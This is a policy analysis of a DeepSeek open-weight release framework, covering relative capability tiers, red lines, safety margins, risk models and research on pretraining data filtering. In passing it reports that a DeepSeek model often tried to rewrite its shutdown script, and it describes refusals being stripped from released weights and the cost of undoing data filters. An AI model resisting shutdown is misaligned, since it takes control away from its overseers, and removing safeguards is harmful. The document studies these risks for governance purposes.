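The candidate in the example above scored 71 for manipulation, against 66 for the best open-weight model and 69 for the frontier. If a year later the best open-weight model scored 76 and the frontier 82, the same candidate would be L1. DeepSeek would no longer need a safety margin, a red-line analysis or the committee's approval in that area.

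How quickly this happens depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the gap from benchmark scores collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

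A model that equals the frontier today is L3. It becomes L2 when a better closed model appears, which may take only weeks at the current pace. It becomes L1 when open-weight models overtake it. If the gap between open-weight models and the frontier stays constant, that will take slightly longer than the gap itself. With Raschka's figure for the gap, an average L3 model would become L1 after about three months. With Epoch AI's figure for cyberattacks, it would take six or seven months, so a year is more than enough in either case.

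For most models, an L3 rating would delay an open release rather than prevent it. Defenders could still use the six-month delay to repair the flaws that a strong hacking model can find, with help from the hosted version of the model. But the rule does not require any repairs before the tier drops. DeepSeek would face fewer conditions because rivals had published stronger models, even if the world was no better prepared.

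The gap may also change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues for graded forms of release, describes open-weight models as rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. L2 spans the gap between *O* and *F*, so if that gap shrank to almost nothing, nearly every new model would be either L1, with few conditions, or L3, with the strictest. L2, where DeepSeek is supposed to weigh mitigations and staged release, would rarely apply.

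### One developer's release changes everyone's tier

Only L2 and L3 releases raise *O*, the open-weight yardstick, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the best model already available. If every developer followed DeepSeek's rule, *O* would therefore rise only after someone had done a red-line analysis and obtained approval.

Other developers are not bound by that rule. Suppose a rival with no safety process publishes a model that scores 77 in cyberattacks, when the previous best open-weight score was 62. A DeepSeek candidate that scores 64 would drop from L2 to L1, and any candidate it builds with a score of up to 76 would also be L1. DeepSeek could publish all of these with routine checks, and any other company with a similar policy could do the same with its own models.

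Many developers could release models that raise the standard for comparison. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts at least seven Chinese developers whose highly capable systems anyone can download. CNAS is alarmed by Chinese AI in general, but the count does not depend on its view of the danger. The Chinese government has not so far kept the standard low by restricting such releases. Webster infers from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not see an unacceptable risk in any of them.

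The rule also gives companies a reason to let others release first. A company that publishes the strongest open-weight model has to meet the L2 conditions, but it can avoid them by waiting until someone else has published a slightly stronger one. The effect on DeepSeek may be small, since it gains customers and reputation from releasing early. But if several companies adopted the same rule, only the first to release would have to meet the conditions, and a company without such a rule might be the most willing to go first.

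DeepSeek could limit the problem by leaving a rival's release out of the reference set for a few months, or until outside testers had examined it. It could also record the highest tier a model had held and require a new red-line analysis before treating that model as L1. The press accounts mention neither measure. Under the rule as they describe it, a rival's model counts as soon as people can download it.

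### The case for relative thresholds

DeepSeek compares models to judge marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If criminals can already download a strong hacking model, publishing a weaker one adds little to what they can do. Withholding it would deprive researchers and companies of a useful model without making anyone noticeably safer.

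If attackers always use the best model they can download, the danger from open weights in an area depends only on *O*. When DeepSeek publishes a candidate, *O* becomes the larger of *O* and *s*. An L1 candidate leaves *O* unchanged, so it adds no danger. An L2 candidate raises *O* by *s* − *O* and gives people unsupervised use of a capability that they could previously get only through a monitored service. An L3 candidate raises *O* to the frontier or past it. Under this assumption, the three tiers follow marginal risk quite closely.

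Establishing that one model scores lower than another is also much easier than setting a fixed threshold. To set a threshold, DeepSeek would have to know which benchmark score corresponds to a serious danger, and nobody knows that with much confidence.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated as computing gets cheaper. The EU's AI Act uses both a relative test and a fixed one. A statement by the drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, explains that the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is close to DeepSeek's definition of L3. The drafters expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 providers. But the Act also set a threshold of 10^25 computing operations used in training. Over time, more developers pass a fixed number like that, including some whose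 models are nowhere near the frontier, while a relative rule continues to apply to the leading models.

Like DeepSeek's policy, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a document on the website of the evaluation organisation METR, is less strict about weaker models. It drops one security requirement for models weaker than the open-weight models on the market.

Attackers will not always use the best available model, though. Some will use a weaker one because it runs on cheaper hardware, is easier to fine-tune or has refusals that are easier to remove. A model can also have the lower score in an area and still be better at the one task an attacker needs. An L1 release is therefore likely to add some risk, but less than a comparable L2 release would.

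### Small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% compared with the year before. Each developer can truthfully report that its own release changed little. But after ten such releases the chance is 1.05^10, or about 1.63 times the original, even though nobody approved or had to consider a 63% increase.

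The problem arises when developers compare each release with the world as the previous release left it, because the calculation then leaves out earlier increases. Comparing each release with the world at a fixed date, or with a world that had no open-weight models of that strength, would include them.

DeepSeek addresses this objection. According to Cheng, the company's risk estimate for each harm records a release's *marginal contribution* and *cumulative contribution*, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. The ethics committee can therefore see the total contribution as well as what the latest release adds, and DeepSeek has committed not to proceed with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

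Recording cumulative contribution improves on a purely marginal test, but Cheng does not report any level that would stop a release or move a model to a higher tier. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's total covers only its own releases or those of all developers. Only a total for all developers would show the accumulation that the objection is about.

The red lines set a firmer limit at L2 and L3. They describe dangers rather than rank models, so they should not move when rivals publish stronger models. DeepSeek could keep raising the best open-weight score by two points at a time, but each L2 release would need a new red-line analysis, and eventually a release would come too close to a red line.

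L1 has no such stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model crosses a red line at a score of 75 and another company publishes a model that scores 85. A DeepSeek candidate scoring 80 would be past DeepSeek's red line, but it would also be L1, and L1 models do not need the red-line analysis that would show this. DeepSeek might still hold it back under its general commitment not to release models with unacceptable risk, if the routine evaluation measures danger on an absolute scale. DeepSeek could close the gap more reliably by requiring a red-line analysis for every candidate whenever the best open-weight model in that area has reached, or may have reached, a red line.

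### Where DeepSeek's present models would probably fall

DeepSeek has not announced a tier for any of its models, but the evidence on V4 Pro 0813 points clearly to L1. Concordia AI tested the model in areas that cover all four of DeepSeek's areas, and placed it behind the best open models in every area tested.

Two estimates of the gap to the frontier also suggest that DeepSeek has some way to go before it reaches L2, and further before L3. CAISI put the April version of V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Raschka ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is newer than the Kimi model in Concordia AI's comparison, as the strongest open-weight model and calculates that it is three months behind. The two figures come from different benchmarks and different months, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the distance between DeepSeek and Moonshot.

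The tier is least certain for manipulation, because V4 Pro 0813 did worse than rival models at avoiding harmful persuasion. This doesn't affect the tier if DeepSeek compares models by capability. If it compares them by risk, as Cheng's wording suggests, V4 Pro 0813 might match or exceed the riskiest downloadable model and become L2. The same uncertainty applies to loss of control, given how often the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script.

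V4.1 Flash is harder to place in a tier. Fangcun AI tested mainly its behaviour, and those results do not show how its capabilities rank against other models'. L1 is still the most likely tier, because if V4.1 Flash led other open-weight models in some dangerous skill, people would probably have noticed in the weeks since its release.

On this evidence, the policy would have let DeepSeek publish V4 Pro 0813 after a guardrail-free evaluation and its other routine checks. The stricter conditions would start to apply once a DeepSeek model overtakes Kimi K3.1 Pro, or whatever has replaced it by then, in at least one area. To reach L3 in cyberattacks, DeepSeek would also have to catch up with the closed models, and this is the field where Epoch AI found open-weight developers furthest behind their overall position.

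## Red lines and the required safety margin

At L2 and L3, DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis of how much harm a candidate model could do, which its ranking against rival models doesn't show. The analysis compares the candidate's residual risk, the risk left after mitigations, with a described level of danger. At L3, the result must also leave a safety margin.

### The framework behind the red lines

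DeepSeek takes its red lines from an outside framework. According to Guancha, the analysis follows version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published jointly by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework covers risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance, according to AI45Lab, a website that collects the project's documents. DeepSeek seems to need the framework mainly for its thresholds, since the company has its own tiers, mitigations and ethics committee.

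The name is easy to confuse with that of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a separate official series from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Version 2.0 came out in 2025, and the latest version, 3.0, came out in 2026.

Version 1.0 of the framework that DeepSeek uses came out in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied it to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). That report uses red lines to mark intolerable levels of risk and yellow lines to give early warning, which creates three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone as usual, need stronger mitigations and tighter control in the yellow zone, and should suspend development or deployment in the red zone. The laboratory found that no model crossed a red line.

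The 2025 report covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated all of these in version 1.5 except collusion and the biological and chemical risks.

According to Guancha, version 2.0 has five types of red line in four areas and keeps the three dimensions that version 1.0 used to describe a risk. The clearest change from the 2025 report, which had seven areas, is that the different ways of losing control of a model now seem to fall under one heading. Version 2.0 may have appeared in July 2026, when Concordia AI held a forum in Shanghai. Sina Tech (新浪科技), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), reports that the forum launched five pieces of work, including a grading standard, but does not name them.

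The accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention only red lines, so it is unclear whether version 2.0 keeps the yellow ones. The tiers are a poor substitute for yellow lines as an early warning, because the L2 boundary moves up whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, while a yellow line stays at a defined level of danger.

### Five red lines in four areas

None of the press accounts lists the five red lines, but Guancha describes the outcome DeepSeek wants to prevent in each area. The red lines are presumably severe forms of those outcomes.

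| Risk area | Outcome DeepSeek wants to prevent | Probable number of red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A model launches large-scale attacks | 1 |
| Chemical and biological | A model makes it easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use a weapon | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | A model persuades or deceives large populations, or sways decision-makers with great influence | 1 |
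| Loss of control | An AI system departs from its goals and eventually escapes human control | 1 |

The numbers in the last column are inferred. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, tested V4 Pro 0813 in five areas. These match DeepSeek's four except that chemistry and biology are separate, so the fifth red line most likely comes from splitting that pair. It could also come from splitting loss of control, or from splitting manipulation, since deceiving a whole population and deceiving one head of government are different problems.

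A separate red line for each subject would keep a weak result in chemistry from hiding a strong one in biology, as it could when DeepSeek assigns a tier. But the analysis would still take place only if DeepSeek had first placed the model in L2 or L3.

The descriptions contain no quantities. A "large-scale" attack might disable one hospital group or a country's power supply, and a model might make a weapon slightly or much easier to build. ChinaTechNews writes that DeepSeek refers to the framework's red-line *categories*, so it may have adopted the headings and still be free to decide where the line falls in each.

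### The three dimensions

The framework describes each risk along three dimensions. The *deployment environment* is where a model runs, including the tools it can use, the systems it can reach and the people watching it. The *threat source* is whoever or whatever would cause the harm. The *enabling capability* is the skill that makes the harm possible.

Serious harm generally needs all three. A model that can break into power stations poses little immediate danger on an isolated computer that only its testers can use. The same model is much more dangerous with an internet connection and an owner who wants to do harm. A red line that mentioned only capability would treat the two situations alike.

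The threat source also explains why propensity tests matter more for loss of control than for cyberattacks. In loss of control, the threat comes from the model itself, so its inclinations matter as much as its skill. A cyberattack usually comes from a person, who can remove the model's refusals.

### A cyber red line in both channels

A red line might be, for example, that a model enables a small group without expert skills to shut down hospitals or power supplies across a region. DeepSeek's actual line may differ, but any line against large-scale attacks would raise similar questions.

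DeepSeek controls most of the deployment environment in its hosted service. An attack of this kind takes many steps, from scanning the target to moving between its machines, and the group would have to send each request through DeepSeek's servers. If the group downloads the model instead, it can run it for weeks without DeepSeek knowing.

How a model is released also affects who might misuse it. Some criminals will use a hosted service under a false name, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to describe its targets to a company in another country. Publishing the weights therefore opens the model to cautious, well-funded attackers who would have avoided the hosted version.

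The enabling capability differs between the two channels, even though the weights are the same, because it depends on what attackers can get the model to do. Attackers using the hosted service have to get past both the model's refusals and DeepSeek's filters, while downloaders face no filters and can train the refusals away. DeepSeek should therefore assess the hosted model on what gets through its guardrails, and the downloadable one on everything a competent attacker could make it do.

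Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself, so a small group without experts would still have to do the hardest parts. The model therefore probably stays below this red line whichever channel it is released through, even without guardrails.

If a future model could complete such attacks, DeepSeek might still be able to host it safely, provided the filters worked well and staff closed suspicious accounts quickly. A downloadable version would have the same capability, but nobody would monitor its use and a wider range of attackers could get it, so it is hard to see how it could stay below the line.

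### Risk estimation

DeepSeek estimates how dangerous a release would be by combining its test results with a risk model. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, describes risk models as maps of how a model's abilities could lead to severe outcomes.

A test score alone does not measure risk. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, its developer still needs to know how many groups would use it for an attack, how many would get useful help, and how much that help would improve their chances. A simple risk model multiplies these quantities:

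*extra attacks per year = groups that try × share that get help × increase in each group's chance of success*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups a year would try to use the downloaded model, that all of them would get its help, and that this would raise each group's chance of one successful attack by 3 percentage points. That gives 100 × 1 × 0.03 = 3 extra attacks a year. If only 50 groups would risk using the hosted service, and one in ten of them would get past its guardrails, that gives 50 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.15 extra attacks a year. The downloadable version would lead to 20 times as many extra attacks, although both versions would get the same score in a capability test.

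Cheng lists five things that DeepSeek records for each harm. For the downloadable version in this example, the entries might be:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Severity | Hospitals in one region lose their computer systems for several days |
| Likelihood | 3 extra attacks a year |
| Uncertainty and its source | Between 1 and 8 a year, because tests are a weak guide to success against real networks |
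| Marginal contribution | 1 a year |
| Cumulative contribution | 3 a year |

The marginal figure is lower than the cumulative figure because existing downloadable models already help attackers. In this example, those models raise each group's chance by 2 points and the new release adds 1 more, so the marginal figure is 1 point and the cumulative figure is 3.

Recording the source of uncertainty is a good idea because DeepSeek can then work out how to reduce that uncertainty. If the company doubts that its tests resemble real networks, it can build more realistic tests. If it does not know how many groups would attack, further testing of the model will not help, and it would do better to ask people who investigate cybercrime.

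### How large a margin would be sufficient

The safety margin is *R\** − *R*, where *R* is the residual risk and *R\** is the red line. Suppose the red line in the example is 5 extra attacks a year. The best estimate for the downloadable version is 3, which leaves a margin of 2, but the estimate could be as high as 8, which is over the line. For the hosted version, even the most pessimistic assumption gives only 0.4 a year.

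Whether the downloadable version passes depends on choices that press accounts of the policy don't specify. DeepSeek could use its best estimate and publish the weights, or use its pessimistic estimate and withhold them. It could also measure only the marginal contribution of 1 attack a year, which would raise the margin from 2 to 4. The term "residual risk" suggests using the full 3, since that is what remains after mitigation.

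The exact wording of the condition is uncertain. Guancha writes that the margin must be *sufficient* (充分), and Liu Xiaojie also describes a sufficient buffer. Cheng and ifeng Tech mention only a margin that DeepSeek has documented internally. Without the word "sufficient", any margin greater than zero would technically meet the condition. But Cheng explains the margin as enough room between the model and the red line, so DeepSeek probably intended the stricter reading.

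The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, and gives more detail about its purpose. Developers have to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything a model can do, and mitigations that people bypass or disable. Each of these problems is worse for a downloadable model. DeepSeek cannot withdraw the weights when better attack software appears, and FAR.AI and Prime Intellect have shown how easily people can bypass or remove a DeepSeek model's refusals.

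Published weights would therefore need a considerably larger safety margin than a hosted service. At a minimum, the pessimistic estimate should stay below the red line after DeepSeek's testers have removed the refusals and fine-tuned the model on relevant material. The estimate should also allow for several years of progress in the tools that people could connect to the model. The downloadable version in the example would not meet these requirements.

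DeepSeek itself judges whether the margin is sufficient, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its staff carry out the analysis, its ethics committee must approve the release, and the condition requires only an internal record of the margin. Liu Xiaojie doubts whether developers will keep their voluntary safety commitments when these conflict with business, and a margin without a stated size would be easy to shrink under commercial pressure.

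### Whether the margin needs a number

A critic could say that the L3 condition rules out very little. DeepSeek could call a small margin sufficient when it wants to publish a model and too small when it prefers to sell access, and no outsider could show that either decision broke the rule. The company could then use the margin to explain decisions it had made for other reasons.

This criticism applies to most of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it examined below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and DeepSeek's "sufficient" has the same problem. A year ago, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public safety framework from DeepSeek when it compiled its *Indicator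 Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

The defence is that nobody yet knows how to calculate a reliable number. No one has observed enough AI-assisted attacks of this size to estimate how often they would happen, and there is no comparable record for loss of control. Cheng counts the size of the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve. In *Common Elements* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, METR noted that there was no consensus on what makes a level of risk acceptable.

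People close to DeepSeek's chosen framework also regard the science as unfinished. Researchers from Oxford, MIT, Concordia AI and other institutions contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The heads of Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory sat on the steering committee for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists risk analysis and assessing loss of control among its research priorities.

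A precise number could also do harm. If DeepSeek announced that it would accept a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, its staff might adjust uncertain assumptions until the estimate for a popular model fell to 0.09%. That estimate would look more rigorous than an expert's judgement without being any more reliable.

The defence is convincing as a reason not to set a single probability of catastrophe, but it does not justify having no measurable condition at all. For example, DeepSeek could commit to withholding the weights if an altered copy of the model completes a full attack on a realistic test network in any of 100 attempts. Checking that would not require knowing the yearly chance of a disaster. The number of attempts would be somewhat arbitrary, but DeepSeek would have to choose it before knowing the result, and would find it much harder to change its mind afterwards.

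Even if the model fails all 100 attempts in such a test, its true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, which would be very useful to an attacker who can try thousands of times. The committee would still need judgement to interpret the result, though it would have less freedom to ignore it.

### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

Several groups have tried to define a more precise standard than "sufficient". Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation SaferAI, propose that developers first decide how much harm they will tolerate and how likely it may be, then turn this into pairs of measurable thresholds. When a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness, or the developer may not proceed.

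This method would suit DeepSeek's two channels quite well. DeepSeek could count its filters and account monitoring towards the safeguards required for a hosted model, but not for a downloadable one. The downloadable model would therefore reach its limit at a lower level of capability, which DeepSeek could publish in advance.

SaferAI has also tried to estimate the risks themselves. Papadatos compares current AI risk management with nuclear safety before 1975, when engineers relied mainly on qualitative judgement, and describes nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The models divide an attack into steps and use expert estimates of how much AI helps at each one, much like the simple formula above but in far more detail.

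The nuclear comparison is helpful partly because the first estimates were poor. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that calculated the chance of reactor accidents from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Reviewers later concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but engineers kept the method and improved it. AI developers have a harder task, because attackers, unlike valves, change their behaviour to defeat the safety system. Even so, an early estimate with wide error bars would let others find its weak assumptions, which they can't do with an unexplained judgement.

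Concordia AI, one of the two organisations behind DeepSeek's red lines, already compares models with a numerical limit. Its monitoring platform gives models a risk index in each of several areas. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the highest index rose in a year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the indices had since risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

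DeepSeek could not use this index unchanged for its margin. The GPT and Claude families score consistently low although they are among the most capable models, so safe behaviour must lower a model's score a lot. That makes sense for hosted models, but a downloadable model would get a lower score for refusals that users can remove.

The best-known numerical limits set by a developer have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits xAI with quantitative thresholds but objects that the company does not explain what happens when a model exceeds them. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI accepts a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests.

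In Prime Intellect's tests, the original V4.1 Flash would have met a 1-in-20 limit on two of the three collections of harmful requests, while the altered copy refused almost nothing in any of them. The tests did not use xAI's own questions, but they show that even a precise limit on the original model may not measure how altered copies of published weights behave.

None of this work provides a ready-made margin for an open-weight release. SaferAI's approach comes closest because it separates what a model can do from how well its safeguards work. DeepSeek could apply it first to cyberattacks, where testers can build realistic targets and count successes. For manipulation and loss of control, it could keep relying on expert judgement until better measurements exist.

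### When the residual risk is unacceptable

Cheng writes that if DeepSeek judges the residual risk unacceptable, it will take one or more measures such as pausing the release, substituting another version of the model or removing the dangerous capability.

Pausing is the simplest response and can begin at once, but its value depends on what DeepSeek does during the pause. It might improve the model's training or collect better evidence and then repeat the analysis, or it might just wait until rivals' releases move the candidate down to L1. A firmer rule would end a pause only when a new analysis showed that the risk had fallen.

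Substitution means publishing a different version, perhaps a smaller or earlier one. DeepSeek already has Pro and Flash models, so it could host a powerful Pro model and still publish a weaker Flash model for users to run on their own machines. But DeepSeek would have to test the substitute in full. Developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, and a small model trained this way can gain much of the large model's skill in a narrow field, such as finding software flaws.

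Removing a capability would let DeepSeek publish the rest of the model. Guancha reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models before releasing weights. Such measures also make the models less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills to find and repair flaws. In biology, removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon might also make the model less useful for vaccine research.

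DeepSeek would also have to make sure the skill was gone and not just hidden. In a hosted service, a hidden skill matters less as long as the filters work, but in published weights it may return after a short round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek would itself have to try to restore the skill before counting the removal towards its safety margin.

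## Which safeguards survive a release

For an L2 model, DeepSeek should prefer mitigations that still work after it has published the weights, but few of the measures in its policy do. The table lists the measures Cheng describes and their probable effect on someone who has downloaded a model and intends to cause harm.

| Measure | Does it reach the downloader? | Effect on someone who means harm |
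|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Yes, in the weights | Slows them down, if the filter removed the right material |
| Safety training | Yes, in the weights | Little, once they train the model further |
| Service-level guardrails | No | None |
| Model card and technical report | Yes, as documents | None |
| Licence and acceptable-use terms | Yes, as documents | Little |
| Staged release | Ends when the weights are public | Delays them |
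| Monitoring of public reports | Continues at DeepSeek | None directly, but it can improve later models |
| Security against theft | Ends when the weights are public | None |

Data filtering and safety training are the only safeguards that shape the weights, so only they can limit what a downloaded copy does. Further training can weaken both, but undoing filtering usually takes much more training than undoing safety training.

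### How filtering and safety training work

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of text. A developer that does not want the model to know a subject can remove documents about it from the collection before training. According to Cheng, DeepSeek checks the safety of its data sources and then cleans and filters the text.

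Safety training comes later, and DeepSeek uses both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for it. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model questions with good answers, including refusals, and adjusts the weights until the model answers similarly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

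If a model has been trained on a thousand papers about a dangerous virus, safety training can teach it to decline questions about the virus, but what it learned from the papers stays in the weights, and a little further training can make it use that knowledge again. If the papers were never in its training data, someone has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that this is true of capabilities in general, because pretraining gives a model its abilities more or less indiscriminately, later training mostly makes them usable, and removing an existing ability is extremely hard.

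### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and each on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered the text for some of the models.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data in two stages. A program first searched every document for key terms such as "pathogen" and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the collection. A small language model then classified the remaining documents as ones to keep or drop. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more key terms.

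They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. On the standard test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the choices.

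The filtered models scored near chance on the harder version and about as well as the unfiltered model on general subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them further on text about the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps (each one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards that developers added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

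Further training can damage a safeguard even when no one intends it to. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the ones built with filtered data learned nothing new about the dangerous subject. But circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a topic, quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore destroy this kind of safeguard without noticing.

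A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. In the study, it answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence tested, alone or in combination, withstood both further training and supplied documents.

### Results from 2026

Rathi and Radford filtered single words and phrases instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. Models can learn from short passages like these. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford's models were too small for a meaningful test of weapons knowledge, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead and tried to keep knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

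A 1.8-billion-parameter model whose training data was filtered word by word was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much further training after word-level filtering as after a leading method of unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a finished model lose knowledge. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning.

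Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. They pretrained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They also used medicine as a stand-in for the unwanted subject. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

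Two million tokens is still very little text, roughly the length of 16 novels and about a ten-thousandth of what Glarou and Jaggi used for pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi's figure for filtering alone is also 3,000 times smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the difference probably comes from what the teams measured. Glarou and Jaggi recorded when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer specialised questions. A model can learn the vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns much medicine. Even so, 300 million tokens is clearly not a general measure of how long the effects of filtering last.

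The least encouraging result came in October from Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studied models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. But further training restored almost all of the lost ability, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Most of that model's original loss came from a single family of viruses, so filtering had little effect on its performance on many others.

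### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing. Developers of protein models cannot count on attackers lacking the data, because public databases contain the viral sequences they leave out. For a language model, getting the text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be much harder to get than computing power. They note that the harmless research dataset they used, including its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000. Text that could help someone build a weapon would take more expertise to assemble.

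Filtering the training data protects against individual attackers better than it protects the public, because only one group has to collect the missing text and train the model on it. If that group publishes its altered weights, everyone else gets the restored ability for free. The intruder who replaced Prime Intellect's copy of V4.1 Flash used altered weights that someone else had already made public. DeepSeek should therefore judge a filter by what the best-equipped group willing to share its work could do, rather than by what a typical criminal could afford.

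It is also uncertain whether these results hold for much larger models. The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of 2024, had 671 billion. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models has generally widened as researchers tried larger ones, which is encouraging. The evidence on durability is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models were harder to restore, but in Glarou and Jaggi's tests of filtering alone, the largest model took slightly less text to restore than the smallest. A very capable model might also work out some of the missing material from the text it was trained on, and none of these experiments could test that.

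### Removable modules

With ordinary filtering, DeepSeek would have to either leave a subject out of the model in both channels or do two separate training runs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get versions with and without the subject from one run. They add small modules to a model and, during pretraining, direct most of what it learns about a sensitive subject into that subject's module. Switching off a module removes most of the specialised knowledge and leaves the rest of the model nearly unchanged.

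DeepSeek could keep every module in its hosted service and delete some before publishing the weights. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. When the model was given a small amount of further training, deleting a module prevented the capability from returning about as well as data filtering did, and much better than unlearning. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

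The method also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect, which matters because nobody can correctly label every document in a collection that large. When the researchers labelled only half of the text, the filtered model was as good on the removed subjects as a normal model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the modular model. The modular model therefore kept a good deal of ability, though part of it is general language skill that no developer would want to remove.

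Roland and colleagues warn that dangerous and useful skills may be impossible to separate cleanly when they overlap heavily. They also do not know whether later stages, such as safety training, would preserve the separation, and adding modules would complicate a developer's training system. The method is promising but still experimental, and DeepSeek could not rely on it for its next release.

### What is available in each risk area

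DeepSeek has the best options in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, and dangerous biology is largely knowledge of this kind. A filter could seriously hinder an amateur but would do less against a funded laboratory with its own experts. Filtering should work much the same way for chemistry, but none of these experiments tested that.

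It is unclear whether DeepSeek already filters for this purpose. Cheng's account does not list the subjects that DeepSeek removes, and developers also filter text for spam, personal data or offensive language, which does not remove information about weapons. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 scored above human baselines on selected biology benchmarks, so any filter DeepSeek used on that model left in a lot of sensitive biology.

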